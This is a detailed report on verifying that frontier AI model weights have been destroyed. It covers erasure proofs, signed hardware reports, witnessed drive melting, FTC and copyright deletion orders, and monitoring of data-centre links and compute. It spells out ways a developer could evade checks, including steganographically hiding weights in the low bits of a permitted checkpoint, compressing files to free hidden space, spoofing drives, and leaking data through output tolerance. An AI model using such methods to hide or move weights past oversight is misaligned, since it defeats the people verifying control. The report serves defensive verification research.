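Some memory has to be exempt from the fill because it holds the operating system, the drivers and the erasure program. samdorey expects this could be less than 1 GiB. That is negligible on one machine, but at 1 GiB each, the exempt memory of about 470 machines would total 0.5 TB, enough for a complete 4-bit copy. The verifier can reduce the risk by supplying the operating system and checking that the exempt area contains exactly that. Perito and Tsudik proposed something similar for their sensors, whose working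 memory has predictable contents that the verifier can include in the checksum. Switching off the power afterwards clears the exempt part of main memory, but not the small permanent chips that hold a machine's start-up software. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Help from other machines

A server that no longer has the right data could forward each challenge to a machine that does. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, proved that no erasure protocol can work if such a helper may be arbitrarily close to the verifier. A secure protocol does exist if the verifier can guarantee that the helper is at least some minimum distance away, however small. The timeout enforces this distance because no signal travels faster than light.

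Amodo's 1 ms timeout is far too long to rule out helpers. Light can travel to a point 150 km away and back in that time, so a helper could be in another city. samdorey calls 1 ms a safe overestimate of the time a message takes. It is safe for calculating q, because it assumes the cheater has more time for hashing than it really would, but it weakens the defence against helpers by giving them more time to reply.

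Detecting a helper in the same building takes much finer timing. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own main memory in about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory takes one or two microseconds. A measuring device close to the server should be able to detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Timing is even less useful for disks, because one of the fastest SSDs takes about three microseconds to answer a small request. A reply from another server's memory could therefore arrive sooner than one from the server's own drive.

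Filling every connected machine at the same time is more practical. If the developer wiped the disks one at a time, it could keep moving the model to one that was not being tested. When all the machines are full, none has room to store data for another. A machine could still use another's processors, but this gains little because the hashes must be computed in a particular order. Amodo also uses different hash functions for main memory and GPU memory, each suited to its own processor, so that a server can't easily use its GPUs to rebuild missing labels for its main memory.

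The verifier then has to deal only with connections to the outside. If the cluster is out of service, inspectors can unplug the cables. For cables that must stay connected, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that splits off a copy of the light in every fibre entering or leaving the data centre and records hashes of all the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

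### Shared storage

The shared storage that holds most of a developer's checkpoints also holds other models, training data and customers' files, which the developer is entitled to keep. The developer would have to move those files out before filling the storage completely, then bring them back.

Suppose the system holds 100 petabytes, of which 30 must be kept. Moving 30 petabytes over ten 400-gigabit links takes about 17 hours in each direction. Overwriting all the hard disks in parallel takes about 22 hours, if the servers can compute the fill fast enough. The whole operation would take more than two days. The developer would also need another 30 petabytes of temporary storage, which the verifier would also have to check.

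The greater problem is that someone could copy the model off the machine with the other files before the erasure and restore it with them afterward. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would help show that the restored files are the same as the ones copied off. But matching hashes can't show that the files contained no weights, so somebody has to inspect their contents.

Random sampling makes it feasible, in theory, to check 30 petabytes of storage for a hidden 0.5 TB copy. The copy would take up one part in 60,000 of the storage, so inspectors who examined about 276,000 random pieces of 1 MB each, only 276 GB in total, would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one piece of it. They might not recognise that piece, because a piece of an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted file. The inspectors would therefore have to insist that the developer decrypt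 every sampled piece, and treat anything the developer could not decrypt as a hidden copy.

A permitted model would be an especially good place to hide a banned one. In a full checkpoint's 32-bit copy of the weights, changing the last four bits of a number alters it by around a millionth. A developer could replace those bits throughout a permitted trillion-parameter checkpoint with the 4-bit weights of the banned model. The permitted model would work as before, and each piece of the checkpoint would look like ordinary weights. The verifier could prevent this by setting the last few bits of every returned weight to zero, which would have almost no effect on the permitted model. But there are many other ways to hide data, and nobody can be sure of blocking them all.

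The developer will also object to outsiders reading its customers' files and other trade secrets. Cankaya suggests doing the inspection on isolated computers inside the developer's building. At least three computers would process the same data, including one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Only a very brief result would leave the room, and only if all the computers produced the same one. CIVET, a system for nuclear inspections, is a precedent. It analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

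Leaving the permitted files in place and filling only the free space would avoid the transfers, and the verifier could challenge both the files and the fill. This works only if the files can't be compressed. Text can often be compressed to a quarter of its size, so a developer with 1 petabyte of training text could compress it, hide 750 TB of other data in the freed space, and decompress any passage the verifier asked for. The delay from fast decompression would be hard to distinguish from that of a slow disk.

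Perito and Tsudik describe a better shortcut. To install new software after an erasure, they encrypted it and sent the encrypted version as the fill. Without the key, the encrypted software looked random, so the device had to store all of it to pass the test. The verifier then revealed the key, and the device decrypted the software in place. Permitted files could be returned to a storage system in the same way, so that the drives would be written once instead of twice. The encryption would have to run on equipment that hid the key from the developer and the files from the verifier. No one has tried this at anything close to the scale of a data centre.

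### Signed reports from secure hardware

A processor with a protected area, like those proposed for guarding weights on cloud servers, can also sign a report that it has run a program to erase memory. This is called attestation. The chip signs the results and a hash of the program, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

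This is far quicker than filling the memory with data the verifier chooses and asking for it back. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for the simplest microcontrollers. According to an abstract in the research archive CPS-VO, it requires 0.4 per cent more hardware and takes a few hundred milliseconds per proof.

On AI servers, the protected area doesn't include the drives. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose system signs records of model conversions, assume that an attacker may control the host machine and everything on its drives. A program in the protected area could tell a drive to overwrite itself, but the command would pass through software that the developer controls, which could send it to a simulated drive instead. The program's report would then carry a valid signature even though the model was still on the real drive. The drive could sign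 its own report, but the signature would prove only which drive made the report, and one of the drives in Wei and colleagues' tests reported a successful erasure with all its data intact.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the wires between processor and memory. That is reasonable against a remote hacker, but under a destruction order the party with a reason to cheat owns the building and could carry out such an attack.

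Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that trust in hardware depends partly on whether an approved vendor made it and whether the supply chain was properly observed. An American regulator might trust Intel and NVIDIA. A Chinese inspector at an American data centre would have much less reason to, since the US government could press either company to sign false reports. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments or their own.

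Signed reports may be more useful for keys than for drives. A hardware security module could sign a report stating that it created a model's master key internally, never released it, and has now deleted it. The verifier would have to trust the module's maker, and the limits of cryptographic erasure described earlier would still apply.

### Watching the hardware being destroyed

An inspector can avoid most of these technical questions by watching the developer melt the drives. The inspector doesn't have to trust the drives' software, manufacturer or reported capacity, and doesn't need timing equipment or a graph. Melting also destroys the spare flash, and it is the easiest method to explain to a court or a foreign government.

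The developer's main opportunity to cheat comes before the drives reach the furnace, when it could substitute blank or second-hand drives and keep the real ones. The inspectors should therefore record each drive's serial number while it is still in the server and keep the drive in sight until it is destroyed. Serial numbers can be faked, so before destruction the inspectors should also read some blocks from each drive and compare their hashes with those of the known checkpoints. A match would show that the drive had held part of the model. If the drive is encrypted, the developer would have to unlock it for this check.

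The inspectors should also insist on burning or melting the drives, since a shredder can leave whole chips intact. This takes time to organise for thousands of drives. A three-month training run could fill about 70 petabytes, or 3,500 disks of 20 TB, which would take 58 hours to destroy at one disk a minute.

Shared drives present the same problem as before, because the developer first has to copy the permitted files elsewhere and someone has to check the copies. Melting the old drives instead of overwriting them doesn't make that check easier.

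| Method | What it proves | About which hardware | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | The declared memory was full of the verifier's data during the test | The machines tested together | The declared capacity, and the absence of fast outside help |
| Signed report on a drive | A known program ran and reported that it had erased the drive | The chip that signed | The chip's maker, and the path from chip to drive |
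| Signed report on a key | A security module deleted its copy of the key | That module, and any data that depended on its key | The module's maker, and the absence of other keys or unencrypted copies |
| Witnessed destruction | A physical object no longer holds any data | The object the inspectors saw | The inspectors, and the record linking the object to its server |

For a retired model, it is probably best to treat each part of the machine differently. Drives are cheap compared with GPUs, so the developer could remove them and melt them in front of the inspectors. It could then disconnect the servers from power to clear their memory, and keep the GPUs for other work. The inspectors would still have to examine the small chips on each circuit board that keep data without power, but most of these can't store much of a frontier model.

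A proof of secure erasure is more useful where the developer has to keep the drives, or where inspectors can't visit often. It also suits two governments that don't trust each other's chips, because the test relies on arithmetic that both can check. But no one has run it on a whole AI cluster, and the largest single fill Amodo measured was of one 1 TB drive.

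## Relying on the developer's certificate of destruction

Regulators that have ordered companies to delete AI models have relied on certification rather than asking for proofs of erasure or melted drives. The company states that it has complied and faces penalties for lying, but nobody inspects. Certification costs almost nothing and exposes no trade secrets. It also nominally covers copies that no inspector knows about, because the company swears that it has destroyed every copy. But the evidence comes from the party that may gain most from a false statement.

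The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used this method most. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* lists five FTC settlements between 2019 and 2023 that required companies to delete algorithms. It quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, explaining that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. If a company forgets an old model on a backup tape, it earns nothing from that copy and the order still mostly achieves that aim, whereas an order to destroy a dangerous model fails if one usable copy survives.

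| Order | Time allowed for deletion | Proof required | Independent check on deletion | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | 90 days | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury | None | No clause |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | 90 days | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury | None reported | No clause reported |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | 45 days | Yearly certificate from the chief executive | None reported | Company must tell recipients to delete |

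### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and sold its own face-recognition software under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that it had used customers' photos for face recognition without their consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to "delete or destroy any Affected Work Product", meaning any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. This definition covers a model even if most of its training photos came from elsewhere, and it probably also covers later models built from that model's weights.

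Everalbum could keep anything that a court or another law required it to preserve, but it had to describe the material in detail, name the legal duty, and swear to its destruction within 30 days after the duty ended. An order to destroy a frontier model could include the same clause so that the developer has to declare any copies it is keeping as evidence.

The order let the FTC demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and have investigators pose as customers. There is no public sign that it used these powers to check the deletion. An investigator posing as a customer might have discovered that Everalbum was still selling an old model, but only if they recognised it. The order didn't require the company to hand over a hash or fingerprint of each model before deleting it, so the FTC would have had nothing to compare a suspicious file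 with.

The order also did not cover customers' copies. Everalbum had to give the order to its directors, managers and any successor company, but not to the businesses that used its software. If one of those businesses was running an older model on its own machines, Everalbum had no duty to ask for it back.

A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, had to report on its compliance. The FTC agreed to publish the report after a privacy group asked it to, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022. Its only sentence on deletion states that the company had submitted its written statements on time, "confirming it deleted the data required". The only exhibit is a set of more than 30 forms in which staff acknowledge receiving the order.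 The public can see when employees received the order, but not how many models the company deleted, where it kept them or how anyone searched for them. The sworn statements on deletion are separate documents and may contain more.

Mintz concludes from this report that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That is probably true, but the evidence is the company's own statement, which is believable mainly because Paravision had so little reason to lie. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, and Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms when the FTC made the order final. By 2022 it was selling models that it said it had trained on other photos. A secret copy of the old models would have carried legal risk and had hardly any commercial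 value.

### WW, Kurbo and Rite Aid

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-management app for children. The FTC accused them of collecting children's data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. They paid $1.5 million, and a court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. The law firm Wiley's newsletter, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), quotes the settlement's deletion clause, which is almost identical to Everalbum's.

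It is unclear whether the clause had any effect. A commentary on JD Supra noted that nothing indicated whether the companies had any algorithms to delete. A company with no affected models could truthfully swear that it had destroyed all of them, and an outsider could not distinguish that certificate from one that followed a real deletion unless the order also required a list of what the company had destroyed.

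The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC announced a settlement in December 2023 that required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance* reports that the company had 60 days to identify everyone who had received photos or videos and instruct them to delete their copies.

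This improved on the Everalbum order by making the company trace at least some of the copies outside its control. But a recipient could ignore the instruction, and Rite Aid would have no easy way of knowing. The settlement required independent assessments only of the company's information security. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on that subject, partly by vetting many of its suppliers orally and keeping no supporting documents. That history made Rite Aid an obvious candidate for an outside check on deletion as well. Like Paravision, however, it had little to gain from cheating, since by its own account it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier.

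### OkCupid and Clarifai in 2026

In the most recent case, no order required the deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that there was no formal agreement and no limit on how Clarifai could use them. The FTC began investigating in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026.

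The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It has no deletion clause, and Clarifai isn't a party to it. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) and The Next Web take these details from Reuters, and neither reports any outside confirmation.

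As far as these accounts show, the certificate to the regulator covered only photos, and the assurance about models went to a member of Congress who had no order to enforce. Clarifai had held the photos for almost 12 years, and in that time it could have licensed the models to customers or built new models from them. Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data, but it could still have shared the models.

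The FTC may require deletion less often in future. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available. A recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. If the FTC does order fewer deletions, there will be few new cases from which to learn how well certification works.

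### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright holders can also seek destruction under Section 503 of the US Copyright Act, which allows a court, as part of a final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for such an order covering GPT models that incorporated its articles. No court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model, under copyright law or any other law.

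A judge would first have to decide whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it has memorised, or an article for reproducing them. On a similar question in November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Even a judge who accepted that the weights were a copy could refuse to order their destruction, because under the American statute a court only "may" do so. Destroying a whole model over a small share of its training data would be a severe remedy if the developer could pay damages instead.

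The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required a narrower kind of destruction, which covered pirated books but not any model trained on them. A group of authors had sued Anthropic over its use of books, including millions it had downloaded from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them.

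Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic has 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the files, but may keep any it has a legal duty to preserve. The authors have the same difficulty as the FTC, since only the company can search its storage for every copy of the books. A surviving book file would matter much less than a surviving model, because the authors have been promised money and anyone can still find the same books on pirate sites.

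### Cambridge Analytica's certificate

The best-known case of a disputed certificate involved Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, collected the data through a personality-quiz app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and to Christopher Wylie of Eunoia Technologies. Facebook (2018) says it discovered this in 2015, removed the app and demanded certificates of destruction. Kogan, Wylie and Cambridge Analytica all provided them. In March 2018, Facebook received reports that some of the data still existed, and it suspended all three from its platform while it investigated.

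These certificates went to a private company, so a false one probably wouldn't have been perjury. Facebook could sue or cut off access, but it couldn't search anyone's servers. The reports took more than two years to reach Facebook, and they came from journalists whose main source was Wylie, one of the people who had certified destruction.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, later carried out its own investigation. Its letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) describes people using personal email accounts for work and sharing data through file-transfer sites. Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation* and DIGIT report that investigators found data in several places, apparently from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica. They couldn't always establish whether it was the Facebook data. They also learned that Cambridge Analytica had planned to move its data abroad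 to avoid the ICO, but it went out of business first.

The ICO then required everyone it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data. It may have had no better option after so many parties had held copies, and the data was worth much less by then. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes the FTC's 2019 order, which required Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from the data. The company had stopped trading in May 2018, so it no longer had a business to protect by telling the truth.

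### What makes a certificate credible

A company that cared only about money would compare what it could gain from a hidden copy with what it could lose. If G is the value of keeping the copy undetected, L the loss if someone finds it, and p the chance that someone does, lying pays when

(1 − p)G > pL

Suppose a developer values a secret copy at $1 billion and puts the chance of discovery at 5 per cent. The loss from being caught would have to exceed $19 billion to deter it, which is more than any regulator is likely to impose. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a loss of just over $1 billion would be enough. Penalties alone can therefore make a certificate credible when the hidden copy is worth little, as with Paravision's old models, but for a valuable model the authority also needs a way to detect a false certificate.

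Personal liability helps because the company gets most of the gain from a false certificate, while the executive who signs it risks a salary, a reputation and possibly prison. But perjury requires a person to state something they don't believe. A chief executive who signs because a subordinate said the model was gone has committed no crime if a copy turns up on a repair bench. Signatories may even be safer legally if they don't look too closely.

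An order can reduce that problem by requiring a more specific certificate. It could require the company to list the storage systems, cloud accounts and outside holders it searched, the hash of every file it erased, and the names of the people who did the work. The engineers who run the storage should sign for the systems they manage, since they know where copies tend to collect. A false statement about a named account on a named date is much easier to disprove and prosecute than a general assurance that every copy was destroyed.

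The order should also say what happens if an honest company finds another copy after certifying destruction, as it probably will. Reporting the copy means admitting that a sworn statement was wrong, so a nervous company might quietly delete the file or ignore it. Reducing the penalty for prompt correction would lead companies to report more of these copies. The Everalbum order has no such provision.

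Independent assessors could test the developer's account against its storage logs and bills, and interview the people who carried out the search. The authority should choose the assessors, because one who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Assessors are good at catching carelessness but less likely to catch a copy that somebody deliberately kept out of the logs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify compliance after a shutdown order, but none of the FTC's deletion clauses require this.

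An insider might reveal such a copy. If n people know about it and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent if two people know and about 92 per cent if 50 do. But colleagues influence one another, so the true chance could be well below that. Rewards for reporting, and a ban on confidentiality agreements that prevent it, would raise q.

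Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a company that uses a hidden model than one that only stores it, because serving a frontier model to customers takes many machines and staff, some of whom would notice. A single employee with access can copy a half-terabyte file without telling anyone.

### Small models and frontier weights

Nobody has publicly tested the FTC certificates, so it isn't known how many were accurate. Nobody seems to have looked for false ones, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that all the certificates were true. Cambridge Analytica's certificate is equally weak evidence that such statements are usually false, since the case became famous because reports contradicted the certificate.

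Even if every FTC certificate was accurate, the companies had less to give up than a frontier developer would. Paravision had replacements on sale, Rite Aid had abandoned its system, and Kurbo may have had no models to delete. A face-recognition model is also much cheaper to retrain than a frontier model. A frontier developer ordered to destroy its best model would lose its main product and have to either pay for another very large training run or fall behind its competitors, so its G is far larger.

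The task is also larger for a frontier developer. A small company may be able to list every place it keeps a model, and its chief executive may know the engineers who trained it. At a frontier developer, so much of the copying is automatic that the chief executive could sign the certificate in good faith and still be wrong. For a frontier model, an honest mistake is probably a more common danger than perjury.

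A large developer has much more to lose from signing a false certificate than a failing start-up does. Its customers would leave if it were caught lying to a court, and its investors could sue it for misleading them. It also has lawyers and compliance staff, and some of its thousands of employees care a great deal about AI safety. These pressures make a false certificate less likely, but they depend on somebody eventually finding a copy the developer kept.

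Perjury penalties would also do little if a government wanted the model kept. Prosecutors decide whether to bring perjury charges, and a government that had secretly asked a developer to preserve a copy for military use would not want to prosecute. The signed certificate would then give a foreign inspector little reassurance, however severe the penalty for lying.

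## Ruling out undeclared copies

Inspectors checking a developer's list of the copies it holds must establish that every entry is accurate and that no copy is missing. They can test an entry by going to the drive listed. Testing completeness is much harder, because they don't know where to look for an unlisted copy.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one takes many kinds of evidence, and a sceptic can still ask about a team or building that nobody mentioned.

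### The argument against confirmation

A sceptic could argue that no outsider can ever confirm a model's termination, for four reasons:

1. A usable copy of a frontier model fits on one drive.
2. Someone may have made that copy before inspectors arrived.
3. A stored file gives off no signal that would lead inspectors to it.
4. An inspection clears only the places that inspectors examine.

If all four statements are true, inspectors could search every building the developer owns, find nothing, and still be unable to rule out a copy somewhere else.

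The argument shows that inspection can't provide certainty, but no arms-control inspection has done so either. A court or a rival government mostly wants to know how likely a hidden copy is. That depends on how far each of the argument's statements holds in the particular case, and the authorities can weaken some of those statements by preparing early.

Of the obstacles to ruling out undeclared copies, inspectors can do least about the size of the file. A model stored at 4 bits per weight would need 40 trillion parameters to fill a 20 TB hard disk. Models keep growing, and Kimi K3 already takes up about three times as much space as a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, but disks are growing too. Larger files do take longer to move, which helps if somebody controls the ways out of the building.

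### Custody from the start of training

If inspectors watch the site from the first day of a training run, no useful copy of the weights can predate them, because the weights start as random numbers. Anyone who makes a copy later has to do so under observation.

The simplest tool is a register of copies. For each copy, the storage software would record the checkpoint, the drive, the time and the person or program responsible, then add a second entry when the copy was erased. At the end of the run, the inspectors would subtract the erasures from the copies made and ask to see whatever remained. The entries have to be automatic, since a developer's systems create far more copies than its staff could write down. The register would miss any copy made outside the storage software, so its totals could agree even if an undeclared copy existed.

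Cankaya's list of rules that rival states might adopt includes one requiring developers to commit the hash of every checkpoint to at least one independent body, without revealing the weights. A developer would do this before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous, so it could not later deny that a checkpoint had existed, or hand over a weaker model for destruction and keep the real one.

The independent body would also want evidence that the hashes came from the real training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests rerunning parts of the training and comparing the result with the recorded hash. A verifier could start from one checkpoint, repeat the next few hundred steps on the same text, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This works only if the calculation gives exactly the same numbers each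 time, which takes some engineering. Even then, the hash can't be used to tell how many copies exist, because every copy of a checkpoint has the same hash.

The register and the hashes therefore need a third element, confinement. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights in the data centre where the developer trained it, or in a small number of others, so that a monitoring party knows where every copy runs. They rate this as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. MIRI's 2026 summary of their work describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult but perhaps doable if a few data centres can protect the weights from theft.

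"Theft" is a little misleading here, since the developer or its own government may want to take a copy out. Custody therefore has to guard against the owner as well as the outsiders that ordinary security keeps out, so foreign or independent staff would need a say in how the site runs. Harack and colleagues believe that no civilian AI data centre can yet withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching that standard will take years of intense effort.

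Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative arrangement in which most of a model's calculations could run anywhere, but one small part, such as a single layer, would run only at a monitored site. Nobody could then use the model without the site's operators knowing. This would work only if the missing part were very hard to reproduce, which is doubtful for a single layer, because developers already repair models with missing parts by training them a little more.

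Custody has two larger drawbacks. It has to cover every frontier training run, because nobody knows at the start which model will turn out to be dangerous. It is also hard to combine with serving a model to many users, as is RAND's advice to keep fewer copies, so it suits unreleased models best.

Outside custody of this kind can't be applied to past training runs, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have trained a model under it. Copies of the models in service today could have been made before any inspection, and a register started now could not rule them out.

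### Monitoring what leaves the site

Inspectors guarded factory exits under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The method worked because a missile needs a large vehicle and a road. A model can leave over a cable, and quickly.

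| Speed of the link | 0.5 TB (4-bit copy) | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 14 TB (full checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 2 min 40 s | 19 minutes |
| 60 gigabits per second | 67 seconds | 4 min 27 s | 31 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

A link running at 60 gigabits per second can transfer the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half minutes. Cankaya and colleagues describe links of 100 gigabits per second as typical at the edge of a data centre. An inspector who visits once a week would almost certainly miss such a transfer.

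Based on the last row of the table, one option is to cap the speed of the links. If a training site could send out only 1 megabit per second, a 4-bit copy would take 46 days to leave, giving monitors time to notice. A site that only trains a model could probably operate under a low cap if the developer also tested the model there instead of sending each version to another data centre. A public service couldn't operate under such a cap, because it has to send out far more data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering customers at full speed could send out about 40 gigabytes per second, so a half-terabyte copy would equal less than 13 seconds of that traffic.

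If the links have to stay fast, the alternative is to record everything that crosses them. The network device mentioned earlier, which Cankaya and colleagues proposed in a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, would do this at the boundary between the AI machines and the outside world. Data would pass through it in several steps:

1. The device overwrites those parts of each data packet that a sender could fill in freely, and sends the packets on to a fixed timetable, so that neither the spare fields nor the timing can carry a message.
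2. It computes a hash for each group of packets and sends the verifier the hashes and nothing else.
3. The operator of the cluster keeps the data itself.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Computers there rerun the model to check that the recorded answers really came from the recorded requests.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple glass splitters give each side a copy of whatever the other's equipment sends, so the operator can see that only hashes reach the verifier. The overwriting in the first step needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

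Storing the data would be affordable. For the 100,000-GPU cluster, the paper estimates that the operator would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes.

The record is useful for a destruction order because it lasts. If 500 GB of weights left the site during training and each hash covered 1 GB, 500 of the stored hashes would belong to the stolen copy. An auditor who challenged a random 1 per cent of all hashes, even years later, would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 500. The operator would then have to explain that data or fail the check.

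The design has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Nobody has built and tested the whole device. The design also assumes that data has no other way out, so guards would still have to control what people carry, including drives, which are much easier to carry than missiles, and sensors would have to detect radio and other signals.

The permitted traffic could also leak data. Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to send data. In the authors' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a 1 TB model out in under three days. That is roughly a thousandth of the speed of an open link, but still too fast to keep the model secure. They think engineers can prevent most of this leakage by making the answers exactly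 reproducible, and DeepSeek has already published software for this.

Harack and colleagues describe another kind of boundary, which encrypts all outgoing data with keys from both the operator and the verifier. Anyone could copy the encrypted data, but nobody could read it without both parties' help, as with the split keys described earlier. This would suit a training site, but not a public service whose customers need readable answers. Harack and colleagues warn against relying on any single boundary, because a verifier who sees everything that crosses it still won't fully understand the data.

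Some copies also leave the original site with permission, for testing or sale. Each destination then needs the same monitoring as the original site, and the overall protection is limited by the site with the weakest monitoring.

### Watching for use

A stored file gives off no signal, but anyone who wants to benefit from a model has to run it, and that takes hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power exists in a known and finite quantity. The more of it a country accounts for, the less remains for secret use. A verifier could therefore look for machines whose work nobody has explained instead of looking for the file.

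*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three of them monitor the chips, using security features built into the chips, taps on the links between them, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. The paper covers activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, such as training a frontier model or serving one to the public. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think these three layers all need much more research before they could resist a determined state, but they found plausible ways to deal with every problem they identified.

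A developer that kept a copy to resume its business would be fairly easy to catch, even without special equipment, because customers would notice the model was back. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could often detect a powerful model in wide use from its effects on an economy or an army. They name two important exceptions, AI development and cyber operations. A government that secretly kept a banned model would probably want it for those purposes.

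Small-scale use is even harder to detect. The eight-H100 server that can hold a 4-bit trillion-parameter model draws only around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 14,800 tokens per second for an eight-GPU server in its service. A lone server with a larger model and little spare memory would be much slower, but even at 1 per cent of that speed it would generate nearly 13 million tokens a day, or about ten million words.

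Whether one hidden server matters depends on why the authorities wanted the model destroyed. If they were worried about mass unemployment or a flood of propaganda, one server is no great threat. But Harack and colleagues note that even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. Monitoring that detects only thousands of chips isn't much help against that danger.

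A verifier could also try to stop a hidden copy from running. Harack and colleagues suggest that governed chips could run only models whose fingerprints are on an approved list. Scher and Thiergart think such controls could be ready in two to six years, but nearly all AI chips would need them. They consider the approach feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than 64 advanced chips, and probably hopeless for one that runs on consumer hardware. A model that needs eight advanced chips is closer to the hopeless case. The list would also have to account for the millions of openly published models that people run today.

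Watching for use also tends to detect copies late. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a system which detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but not a warning. Likewise, by the time inspectors see a hidden copy in use, its owner may have finished the work they feared.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can examine only a limited number of places, but a developer's staff may know about others. The remaining three layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. All three can provide evidence about every part of an agreement, including whether a country has left something out of its declaration, and none needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be working within a year.

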